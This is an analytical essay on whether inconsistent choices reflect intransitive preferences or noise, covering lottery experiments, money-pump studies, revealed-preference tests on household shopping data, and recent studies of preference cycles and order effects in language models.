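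Loomes, Sugden and Starmer reported experiments in 1989 and 1991 in which people's cyclical choices ran mostly in one direction. They suggested that intransitive preferences might also explain preference reversals. In 1993 Sopher and Gigliotti replicated one of the experiments and could not reject a model with transitive preferences and random errors. Starmer and Sugden replicated it again in 1998, found the same imbalance, and took this as a sign that the cycles were not just noise.

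As with preference reversals, errors alone can make one cycle more common than its opposite. Suppose that everyone ranks A above B and B above C, and errs on one question in ten. A person needs one mistake to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which has an 8.1% chance, but two mistakes to produce the opposite cycle, which has a 0.9% chance. The first cycle will then be nine times as common as the second, even though nobody has intransitive preferences. If people's rankings differ, the imbalance will usually be smaller.

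According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Butler and Pogrebna based their lotteries on a different idea, the puzzle of nontransitive dice. Imagine three lotteries with equally likely payouts: the first pays $2, $4 or $9; the second $1, $6 or $8; and the third $3, $5 or $7. Each pays $5 on average. If they are drawn separately, the first beats the second five times out of nine. The second beats the third equally often, as the third does the first. Someone who always picks the option that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

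Butler and Pogrebna tested for cycles using weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, and found them with both. Birnbaum replied that neither condition can determine whether preferences are intransitive if people both shift between rankings and make errors. Errors alone can make someone with a fixed ranking violate the triangle inequality, as with the adviser whose majorities were 90%, 90% and 70%.

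However, some of the cycles survived when Birnbaum reanalysed the data with his true-and-error model, which allows for both errors and changing preferences. Most participants fitted transitive preferences, so his objection removes a good deal of the evidence for intransitivity, but seven of the 22 still showed evidence of an intransitive pattern at least part of the time. That share is probably higher than it would be in ordinary choices, because the lotteries were chosen to provoke cycles. Birnbaum also reported that the surviving cycles did not fit the explanation that Butler and Pogrebna had proposed, and Butler published a reply.

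### Cycles made of fast choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani tried to answer this argument with the response-time test, which requires a majority to hold within every time limit. They extended the test's theorem to people with intransitive preferences by replacing the difference between two utilities with a strength of preference, v(x,y), which can be cyclic. If the test reveals a preference at every step of a cycle, and at least one of these preferences is strict, they call this a revealed transitivity violation.

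They applied the test to two older experiments. In the first, Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro asked 60 people to choose between lotteries from two sets of five, one of which was Tversky's set with prizes about five times as large. Each person answered 20 questions 12 times in each of four conditions, which varied how the lotteries looked on the screen and whether there was a four-second time limit. In the second, the brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and his co-authors, 30 people answered ten questions 20 times each. The five lotteries in that study ranged from a 29% chance of $500 to a 41% chance of $400, with each experimental dollar worth one euro cent.

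Alós-Ferrer and colleagues began with a rough check. They called a question fast for a person if her average response time on it was below her median for all decisions. They reasoned that if noise causes most cycles, a cycle should usually include at least one slow question, because people are slow when they are nearly indifferent. The table gives the averages across participants for this check and for the stricter test.

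| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles on which weak stochastic transitivity fails | 20.6% of 95 | 15.4% of 306 |
| Share of those failures with only fast questions | 54% | 90% |
| Possible cycles with a preference revealed at every step | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those revealed cycles that violate transitivity | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Share of all the failures that the stricter test confirms | 19% | 40% |

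Real cycles look much more common under the rough check than under the stricter test. In the Kalenscher data, 90% of the failures consist only of fast questions, but the stricter test confirms just 40% of them. The figures for fast questions are also hard to interpret without knowing how quickly people answered the questions in transitive cycles. If they answered those just as quickly, speed would be of little use in identifying which cycles were real.

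Percentages of cycles can also mislead because cycles overlap. With five lotteries, someone who chooses by a consistent ranking, except that she picks the worst lottery over the best, produces seven different cycles. The number of violations therefore depends heavily on which pairs a person reverses, and a large number may come from a single odd preference.

One participant in the Kalenscher study had a confirmed cycle of preferences. This person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 13 of 20 answers, and the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 18 of 20, but chose the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 12 of 20. The cycle counts as confirmed because each majority held within every time limit. Another participant had a similar cycle, with majorities of 11, 16 and 12, but the researchers count it as undecided because one majority reversed under at least one time limit.

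### How secure are the revealed cycles?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model combining transitive preferences with any form of noise can explain the revealed violations. They describe their count as a lower bound, since some of the undecided cycles may be real. The theorem supports their conclusion when a person's exact choice probabilities and response times are known. But they had only a limited number of answers to each question. They smoothed the response times and checked whether the condition held, without a statistical test of whether it might have held by chance.

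This matters when the majority is 12 out of 20. If the participant in the example were indifferent between the 35% chance of $450 and the 41% chance of $400, their answers would still pass the test in that direction about one time in six. The evidence for the confirmed cycle is therefore no stronger than the evidence for this one preference.

Pure coin-tossing can't account for all the revealed violations. A person who tossed a coin for every answer would pass the test in one direction or the other on about a third of pairs, and on all three pairs of a given triple about one time in 27. A quarter of those results would form a cycle, so about 1% of triples would produce a false violation. Longer cycles would do so even less often. In the two experiments, roughly 4% and 6% of all possible cycles are revealed violations. A more worrying case is someone with strong preferences on most pairs and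 lopsided noise on one, because only that pair has to pass by luck.

The comparison with weak stochastic transitivity is puzzling too. In the Davis-Stober data, the share of intransitive cycles is 20.8% in the paper's main comparison and falls only to 19.2% among cycles with a preference revealed at every step. In the Kalenscher data, it falls from 15.4% to 13.8%. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues see this as a hint that the undecided violations may be as real as the confirmed ones. But if noise had caused many of the violations and the test had removed them, the share should have fallen much further. Either noise caused few of them, or the test removes less noise than intended.

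The claim that the test covers every kind of noise also depends on people choosing faster when their preference is stronger. Suppose the adviser who chooses by distance glances at a map and takes the same time whatever the margin. The alumni centre would then beat the library in two-thirds of her choices within every time limit, and the favourites in the other two pairs would win as often. The test would report a cycle even though her ranking is coherent every day. People who answer by a quick rule of thumb might well behave like this.

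Carelessness seems a less likely explanation. The share of revealed violations was about the same in the first and second halves of the sessions, and the time limit made no clear difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also cite research in which even alcohol had no major effect on how often people violated transitivity. However, when one lottery was plainly better, participants in the scanner chose the other about 22% of the time, which suggests that some weren't paying much attention. Those who did this more often also had slightly more revealed violations, but with 30 participants the relationship could easily be chance.

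### Other readings of the Kalenscher data

Brown and colleagues had already analysed the choices of the same 30 people without response times. Their results look very different from those of a count of cycles, partly because the two methods define a transitive person differently.

| Method | Who counts as transitive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalenscher's index | Anyone with a low score on a numerical index of cycles | 12 of 30 people |
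| Weak stochastic transitivity | Someone with one fixed ranking who errs at most half the time on any pair | Best model for eight people |
| Mixture of rankings | Someone who may change rankings between choices but never errs | Best model for six people |
| Response-time test | Someone whose average strengths of preference fit a single ranking | 86% of cycles with a preference revealed at every step |

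Brown and colleagues compared each model with an unconstrained one that allows any choice probabilities. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one model predicts the data than another, and required a factor of about three to call the evidence strong. They also tried two models based on lexicographic semiorders, the kind of rule Tversky had in mind. These models permit cycles but don't require them.

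Of the seven people best described by models that permit intransitive preferences, four seemed to shift between lexicographic semiorders, and the unconstrained model did best for the other three. One of the four cases is doubtful because a mixture of transitive rankings also predicted that person's choices about 15 times as well as the unconstrained model.

But the seven also leave out two people whom Brown and colleagues couldn't classify, although both transitive models failed badly for them. If we count everyone for whom both transitive models predicted at least six times worse than the unconstrained model, we get eight people out of 30, close to the proportion Birnbaum found in Butler and Pogrebna's data. Some of the eight may still have transitive preferences, because a person who shifts between rankings and also makes errors fits neither model. A quarter is therefore a reasonable guess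 at the largest share of people with intransitive preferences that this experiment can support, unless the response times provide further evidence.

Response times may not add much for the participant with the confirmed cycle. Brown and colleagues found that a mixture of transitive rankings best predicted this person's choices, assuming the two papers number the participants the same way. The three choice frequencies around the cycle add up to 2.15, slightly above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings, but with 20 answers per question an excess this size could easily be chance. The response-time analysis reaches a firmer conclusion because it treats these frequencies as exact.

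Ranyard and his co-authors reanalysed the Kalenscher data in 2020 with a model in which people compare prizes with prizes and chances with chances. The model fitted 14 of the 30 participants well. Working out a separate value for each lottery would guarantee transitive preferences, and the result suggests that many people don't do this. Those 14 participants may still have transitive preferences, though, because someone can compare lotteries as the model describes without being intransitive.

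### Small trade-offs that don't add up

The most common cycles in both experiments give some idea of how real ones might arise. In a typical cycle, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found, a person accepts several small trade-offs and then reverses them all with one large one. Here is one from the Kalenscher data:

| The person prefers | To | Gives up | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% chance of $450 | 38% chance of $425 | 3 points of probability | $25 |
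| 32% chance of $475 | 35% chance of $450 | 3 points of probability | $25 |
| 29% chance of $500 | 32% chance of $475 | 3 points of probability | $25 |
| 38% chance of $425 | 29% chance of $500 | $75 | 9 points of probability |

Someone could make these choices if a large difference in probability bothers her more than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Suppose $25 more in prize money is worth 1 to her and $75 more is worth 3. If she gives a three-point loss in probability a weight of 0.9, she will accept each small trade. But if she gives a nine-point loss a weight of 3.5, rather than 2.7 (three times 0.9), she will trade the last gamble for the one she started with. Tversky expected cycles in the same direction, and his explanation is an extreme version of this one, in which people give small differences in probability no weight.

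The shortest of the common cycles in the Davis-Stober data runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's, even though it uses his chances of winning. People chose a 10/24 chance of $21.62 over a 9/24 chance of $22.89, and an 11/24 chance of $20.35 over the 10/24 chance of $21.62, each time giving up $1.27 in prize money for a slightly better chance. But they chose the 9/24 chance of $22.89 over the 11/24 chance of $20.35, where the prizes differed by $2.54. To explain this cycle as we explain Tversky's, we have to assume that a large difference in prize money counts for more than the sum of the small ones. A rule that people neglect only small differences in probability can't produce both patterns.

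The numbers behind these examples are small. The test revealed a preference at every step of the short Davis-Stober cycle in 48 cases, and 28 of those violated transitivity. But all the counts for this experiment are multiples of four, which suggests the analysis counted each person once per condition across the four conditions. If so, the 28 violations come from seven people out of 12. For the cycle in the Kalenscher data, the figure is 12 out of 18 people.

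All ten of the most common cycles in the Davis-Stober experiment come from the set with prizes $1.27 apart, not the set where neighbouring prizes differ by between $3.13 and $4.96. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think that small steps make it easier for people to accept a chain of trades without noticing where it leads. They add that near-indifference can't explain the result, because their method separates preferences from noise. With a limited number of answers, however, that separation is least reliable when the options are close in value, so false cycles would also be most common there. Asking people these few questions a hundred times each could distinguish the two explanations.

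## When can someone profit from an inconsistent chooser?

In Gustafsson's story, the dean takes $60 from the academic in three trades because her preferences form a stable cycle. If most inconsistency is noise, most people are safer from him than she is. But a noisy chooser can still lose money, and with one kind of noise she can lose far more in a single trade than someone with cyclic preferences would ever agree to pay.

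### What each chooser would pay

The figures below are invented for illustration. We assume that the chooser values everything in dollars, the trader knows what kind of chooser he faces, and making an offer costs him nothing.

If each step of a stable cycle is worth m dollars to the chooser, the trader can charge up to m for every swap.

The next chooser has no cycle but has logit noise of scale s, measured in dollars. The trader asks her to pay a fee f and gives her nothing in return. Accepting costs her f, so the logistic formula gives

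p(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(f/s)).

His average take per offer is the fee multiplied by this probability. A tiny fee earns him little even if she pays it, and she almost never accepts a huge one. With x = f/s, his average take is s × x/(1 + e^x). This is largest when x − 1 = e^(−x), or x ≈ 1.28, so his best fee is about 1.28s. She pays it 22% of the time, so he makes about 0.28s per offer.

A chooser who trembles accepts with probability ε/2 whatever the fee f, so the trader makes fε/2 per offer on average. If ε is 0.2, asking for $1,000 earns him an average of $100. Only her wealth limits what he can take. In general, his average take per offer stays limited only if doubling the fee at least halves the chance that she mistakenly pays it.

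Someone with random preferences never gives up money for nothing, because every utility function she might draw increases with money. But she will sometimes pay to swap one item for another. Suppose A is worth $10 more to her than B half the time and $10 less the other half, and she draws her preferences anew for each offer. Whichever item she holds, half the time she will pay up to $10 to swap it for the other.

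The table gives the trader's average take per offer at three fees. The stable cycle has m = $10, the logit noise has s = $10, and the tremble has ε = 0.2.

| Chooser and offer | Fee of $1 | Fee of $9 | Fee of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cycle, next swap | $1.00 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Logit noise, nothing in return | $0.48 | $2.60 | less than 1 cent |
| Tremble, nothing in return | $0.10 | $0.90 | $10.00 |
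| Random preferences, nothing in return | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Random preferences, swap | $0.50 | $4.50 | $0 |

The trader can also profit when a noisy chooser corrects her mistakes. Suppose she trembles with ε = 0.2 and always values A at $10 more than B. The trader offers her B in exchange for A plus $10, and she accepts by mistake one time in ten. He then offers her A in exchange for B plus just under $10, and she accepts nine times in ten. Each completed round earns him nearly $20 and takes about 11 offers on average, so he makes about $1.80 per offer, compared with $1 per offer if he asked her for $10 in exchange for nothing.

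These figures are too high for an open request for money, because people rarely make errors when the loss is obvious, as with the Zurich students' choices between 98 and 103 tokens. A trader does better to hide the loss in a difficult comparison. Most of Birnbaum and Bahra's students usually picked the dominated urn, so a trader could offer it in exchange for the better one and gain an average of 40 cents per swap. This trade exploits a stable preference that involves no cycle. It isn't a money pump, because the student doesn't return to where she started.

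Foresight can protect someone with a stable cycle, but nobody can plan around a slip she doesn't know she will make. She can still learn from it afterward, which gives the trader a reason to move on to someone else. If s is $10, asking a thousand strangers once each for $12.80 earns him about $2,800, as much as asking one person a thousand times, and none of the strangers has learned from an earlier offer.

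### Is it a loss if her tastes have changed?

Suppose the chooser with random preferences pays $9 to swap A for B and later pays $9 to swap back. She wanted each trade when she made it, but she now has A and $18 less than before, and every utility function she could draw ranks that below her starting point. She can therefore call the whole series a loss even though, as Monroe pointed out, no single choice can be a mistake under the random preference model.

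Someone defending her could reply that this comparison leaves out what happened between the trades. If A and B are two offices, she paid $18 to work each day in the one she liked better that day. The adviser who chooses by distance might reasonably pay to move a meeting closer to her classroom, even if she later pays to move another meeting back.

The defence is much weaker if A and B are tickets for a lottery next month, because holding a ticket for a day gives her nothing. If she knew her tastes would keep changing, she could wait until just before the draw and pay at most once. The trader can sell her a swap only when her preference has changed, so if each mood lasts a day, he can make at most one sale a day.

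### Experiments with real money pumps

Experimenters can easily run a money pump on people who show preference reversals, because someone who chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher has in effect stated the terms they would accept for each trade. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) tried this with real money in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Braga (2003) summarises their design and results in *Preference Reversal*.

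Each participant chose from six pairs of bets and priced all 12, then repeated this in a second run. In one group, the experimenters said they were free to make any transaction that fitted a participant's answers, but they didn't mention a money pump. After the first run, they carried out one round of trades for every reversal. If someone chose the safer bet but priced it at $3 and the riskier one at $5, the experimenters sold her the riskier bet for $5, swapped it for the safer one, and bought that back for $3. She lost $2 of her initial $7.

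| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| With trades | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Multiplying reversals by the average gap gives a rough estimate of what the experimenters could take from each person. This estimate fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the group with trades, and from about $9.10 to $5.70 in the group without. Practice alone seems to have reduced the amount, but losing money reduced it more.

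The experimenters could profit from either kind of reversal. In one of the groups without trades, people reversed 51% of their safer choices and 24% of their riskier ones in the first run. Researchers usually attribute reversals of riskier choices to noise, but they cost a participant money in the same way. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reevaluated existing data and found that when incentives reward people for answering truthfully, a model of stable preferences with error fits as well as any model could. If that is right, much of what a money pump collects under those incentives comes from error.

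These pumps also depended on holding people to prices they had already stated. Braga describes an experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman in which people chose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 cases, someone had chosen the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, and the sum fell between her prices for the two bets. The choices formed a cycle in only 10% of these cases. In about two-thirds, the person took the sum over the riskier bet, despite pricing the bet higher. A trader who needed her consent at each step could not have sold her that bet at her stated price.

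Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran an experiment in which the money pump was the only source of gains and losses. According to Braga's summary, 83 people saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred, and named a fair price for each. They knew they would have to make any trade their answers allowed. Anyone whose prices contradicted their preference lost money and answered the same question again until the two agreed.

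Twenty-nine people reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of trading. By the third and last pair, 40 people had lost money on an earlier pair. Only one of them reversed on the last pair, compared with six of the other 43. The numbers are small, but the people who had lost money had seemed more prone to reversals, so the difference probably understates how much they learned.

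The participants may have learned only to give matching answers. Braga points out that they had no chance of playing the bets, so their real preferences did not affect their earnings.

*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes later experiments in which the lesson carried over to hypothetical questions, including some about the chance of seeing a grizzly bear. Explaining money pumps with made-up examples had similar effects, so people didn't need to lose anything to learn the lesson.

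But Loomes and his co-authors doubt that people learn this lesson in ordinary life. They think people usually meet transparent money pumps only in confidence tricks, and probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. In their experiment, people traded repeatedly in a market where nobody exploited individual inconsistencies. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common. A trader who takes small amounts unnoticed may therefore continue for a long time.

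### Measuring the money pump in shopping data

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, estimate how much a trader could take from ordinary shoppers. Here is an invented household that buys only coffee and tea:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Price of coffee | $6 | $4 |
| Price of tea | $4 | $6 |
| Purchases | 6 coffee, 4 tea | 4 coffee, 6 tea |
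| Cost | $52 | $52 |
| Cost of the other month's basket | $48 | $48 |

In each month, the household could have bought the other month's basket for $4 less. So its first purchase suggests that it prefers the first basket, and its second purchase suggests the opposite. A trader who bought each basket at $48 and sold it to the household at $52 would make $8 in total.

Write x and x′ for the two baskets, p and p′ for the prices in the two months, and p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p. The amount the trader could take is

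p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x).

The money pump index divides this by the household's total spending, p·x + p′·x′. Here it is 8/104, or 7.7%. Echenique and his co-authors say the trader is fictional, and they use him only to measure how severe an inconsistency is.

Echenique, Lee and Shum calculated the money pump index for 494 households in a Midwestern American city, using two years of food purchases grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found inconsistent purchases in 396 households, but the index averaged only about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. They checked only cycles of up to four purchases, because 26 purchases allow about 4 × 10^25 cycles. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that averaging the index over all of a household's violations is impractical for large datasets.

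A single score can't reveal why the household was inconsistent. The coffee and tea purchases could have several explanations:

- The household had a coupon for $2.50 off each coffee in the first month. The first basket then really cost $37 and the second would have cost $38, so the purchases are consistent.
- It had guests who drank coffee in the first month and tea in the second.
- It normally buys five of each, and someone misread the shopping list twice.
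- It takes a high price as a sign of quality and always buys more of whichever drink costs more.

Only the last explanation involves a systematic violation, but the index is 7.7% in every case. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to see whether the household buys the same baskets when the same prices return.

Echenique and his co-authors tested whether errors in the price data could explain the inconsistencies. They used shelf prices, which ignore coupons, and estimated the size of the errors from the coupons people had used. Errors of that size could explain every household's violations. Even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were too large to explain this way. The test shows that price errors could have caused the violations, but it doesn't show that they did. It is also designed in a way that makes it reject consistency too rarely,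 as the researchers acknowledge.

They also show that a person who switches between two utility functions can produce a positive index even when prices barely change. They therefore looked for a higher index in goods for which tastes probably change with the seasons, such as ice cream. The average index was 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring, so they found no sign of a seasonal effect. But other researchers have found that groceries tend to be cheaper when demand for them peaks. A household that buys more ice cream in summer because it prefers ice cream then would look as though it were responding to the lower price.

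Random shopping can also look consistent. When Echenique and his co-authors simulated households that divided their spending among products at random, only three or four of the 494 violated the axioms. The real households, which presumably preferred some products to others, did so about 100 times as often. A low index is therefore poor evidence that someone has coherent preferences.

### What people do when they see their violations

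If people break an axiom by mistake, they should want to correct their choices once they notice. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider when their choices conflicted with an axiom they had selected.

Nielsen and Rehbeck report in their online appendix that 60% of participants selected all six axioms. 64.5% selected none of the control axioms, so participants don't seem to have agreed with everything they were shown. Many participants then revised their choices to fit the axioms they had selected. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded in a 2019 working paper that most of the violations were mistakes, but the published abstract doesn't include that claim.

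Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar method for hypothetical decisions about retirement investments. They showed 596 Cornell students which of their choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms.

People may revise their choices to please the researcher. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the two main approaches in this small literature as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". A participant who has just endorsed a rule may feel awkward about breaking it, even if she still likes her original choices.

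Noise also makes revision rates hard to interpret, because people change some of their answers even when nobody points out an inconsistency. The earlier chooser, who values a sure prize at 1 and a gamble at 0.9, shows the common ratio effect only because of logit noise. If someone asked her both questions again without comment, she would give consistent answers 53% of the time. A researcher who had just explained independence to her might take consistent answers as a sign that she had understood it. Revision rates are therefore most informative when researchers compare them with those of a group that answers the questions twice without any explanation.

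Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, ask more broadly whether a choice is improvable, meaning that a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's goals and optimised perfectly would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. Someone who pays a small fee without reading the bill may be right that checking isn't worth the effort.

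By this standard, paying a fee for nothing is clearly improvable. So is at least one trade in any series that leaves a person with the same thing and less money, provided that she gained nothing along the way. It is much harder to judge a choice that breaks an axiom without leading to a certain loss. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and his co-authors compared three ways of doing so, using the common ratio effect and people's caution about small gambles as test cases:

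| Method | What it implies about the two patterns |
|---|---|
| Check whether the person understood the options | They are not signs of improvable choices |
| Ask how confident she is in her choice | The absence of the patterns is a sign of improvable choices |
| See whether the patterns also appear in similar tasks without risk, where they are objectively wrong | They are signs of improvable choices |

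Each method has weaknesses. Checking people's understanding missed a substantial share of the objectively improvable choices in the tasks without risk, so it may miss many in risky tasks too. People often reported low confidence because they didn't know whether the gamble would pay off or were nearly indifferent, not because they thought they had chosen badly.

The third method went wrong mainly because some people thought the riskless tasks involved risk. When the researchers made the absence of risk clearer, or looked only at tasks that people had understood, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. This result removes one argument for treating the common ratio effect as an error, but does not show whether people would keep those choices if they fully understood them.

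## How much of the inconsistency in language models is noise?

Language models also change their answers to repeated questions, and their choices sometimes form cycles. Researchers have begun to test them with methods developed for people. When these researchers say a model prefers something, they often mean only that its choices look as if they followed a ranking.

Models are easier to test than people in some ways. People remember earlier questions, learn from them and may try to look consistent. A model in a new session has no record of earlier ones, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times and treat the answers as independent.

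The researcher can also see where the randomness enters. A model writes in small units called tokens, such as words, parts of words or single letters. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If it has to answer with the letter A or B, and we ignore all other tokens,

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))/τ)),

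where s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two letters and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user can often change. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random utility model with independent noise. It is the formula for logit noise, with τ in place of σ. A gap of 0.75 between the scores makes the model choose A 68% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 82% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero it always picks the letter with the higher score.

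Researchers have to estimate how much noise there is in people's choices, but they can set it for a language model. They can often also read the model's choice probabilities directly instead of counting answers, though this works only if the choice is the first thing the model writes. A reasoning model first writes a long passage, drawing every token at random, so researchers have to collect many complete answers and count them.

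The scores depend on the whole text of the question, including the order and labels of the options. Suppose a model gives option A a score of 3, B a score of 2 and C a score of 1, and adds 1.5 to whichever option comes first. A researcher sets the temperature to zero and asks "B or A?", "C or B?" and "A or C?". The model picks B, C and A, which is a cycle, and it will produce the same cycle every time because there is no sampling noise in its answers.

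Whether an order effect counts as choice error depends on whether "B or A?" and "A or B?" are the same question. If they are, the model's answers to that question vary, but by a fixed rule, so collecting more answers in the same order won't average the effect away.

However, separate sessions don't show which answers occur together within a block of questions, and the true-and-error model relies on that information. Nothing carries over between a language model's sessions, so its answers reveal only choice probabilities. A researcher could put several questions in one conversation, but then the language model would see its earlier answers, and memory would again be a problem.

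### One noisy scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented the options in both orders and combined the answers. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ², independent of the others:

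p(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All inconsistency in this model is noise around one ranking.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better, and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

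The fall in cycles is evidence that one scale describes the larger models well, but it may only show that they are less noisy. Someone with a fixed ranking who slips on one question in ten produces a cycle 9% of the time, but only 1% of the time if she slips on one in a hundred. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively. Many of the outcomes also differ greatly in value, and people rarely contradict themselves on easy questions either.

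Combining answers from both orders of the options hides position effects, because a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between all the options. Mazeika and colleagues defend their estimates by showing that the utilities of two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels of the options. This makes the average ranking more credible, but the average can be stable even if individual answers depend on the order of the options.

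### Several rankings instead of one

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a single noisy scale is the wrong description of a model's choices. They tested seven models whose weights anyone can download on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

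The researchers measured how far the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity and compared the result with what sampling noise around a single scale would produce. They rejected the single scale in nearly all cases. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. The violations persisted when the researchers analysed each combination of instructions and order separately.

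This result rules out less than the paper suggests. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this is true only when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own variance. If x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, the formula gives p(x,y) = 92%, p(y,z) = 57% and p(x,z) = 69%. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though the noise is independent and the means give a single ranking. The test also relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.

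With so many answers, a test can detect departures from a single scale that hardly matter. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical shortfall exceeded the level expected from noise by only 0.02 percentage points, compared with about nine points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

Labels may cause part of the excess. The researchers replaced A and B with random letters, but their published algorithm draws the letters once for each pair of items and keeps each letter with the same item throughout. If a model tends to choose the letter C over Q, this will look like a preference for whichever item is labeled C. Changing the order or the instructions wouldn't remove the effect, and the paper reports no separate test for it.

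Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. For each answer, a mixture draws one ranking, then either tosses a coin or follows that ranking with logit noise. This combines random preferences with both kinds of error. In 19 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, the estimates indicated more than one ranking.

To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. This is the best evidence in the paper that the inconsistency has a structure shared across items, because random letters could create violations but couldn't help predict choices on the hidden pairs.

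On jokes and cities, the mixture predicted little or no better even though it found several rankings for most of the models, so those extra rankings deserve less trust. The two estimates of nearly five rankings also deserve less trust, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five rankings less reliably from simulated data.

In the other nine combinations, the mixture reduced to a single ranking, or very nearly so, even though the violations were significant. Gemma 3 12B, for example, has one ranking of half-lives, but its choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity by about four points more than a single scale allows. A mixture can't explain these violations, but noise that differs between pairs could, as could label effects or comparisons that use different features for different pairs.

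The rankings don't necessarily represent competing values either. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Denver has only one population, so the model seems to make consistent errors about it.

### Moral choices, one order at a time

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided sampling by reading the first token's probabilities. They asked five models, with extended reasoning switched off, which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. One pair compared a boy setting traps to kill stray cats with the American ambassador joking in Britain about how stupid Americans are.

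The situations came in six blocks of different severity, and each pair appeared in both orders. Each model therefore produced 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities, making 60 sets across all models.

| Description of the choices | Requirement | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ordering | The higher-ranked situation has a probability of at least 50% in every pair | 36 |
| Decisive ordering | The higher-ranked situation has a probability of at least 90% in every pair | 8 |
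| Mixture of rankings | Some mixture of rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 |

Sampling noise can't explain the failures, because the researchers drew no samples. If each situation had a fixed score, the logit formula would produce choices that fit both a weak ordering and a mixture. In the sets that fail either test, a situation's score must depend on what it is compared with or where it appears.

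Most of the failures to form a weak ordering are small, although Wasson and colleagues stress how weak and unstable the orderings are. In 15 of the 24 sets without a weak ordering, only one group of three situations forms a cycle, so reversing a single answer would produce a complete ranking. Together with the 36 sets that have a weak ordering, this means 51 of the 60 sets contain at most one cycle. A set of answers chosen by coin toss would have at most one cycle only about 0.6% of the time.

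A set of seven situations contains 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them rules out a complete ranking of the set. Across all 60 sets, only 39 of the 2,100 groups (1.9%) form a cycle. The same choices can therefore look highly transitive when measured by the share of groups that form cycles, and much less so when measured by the share of sets with a complete ranking. This difference also makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Mazeika and colleagues.

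The effect of order is harder to dismiss as noise. The ranking or the cycles differed between the two orders in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks. The results for Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast changed in every block.

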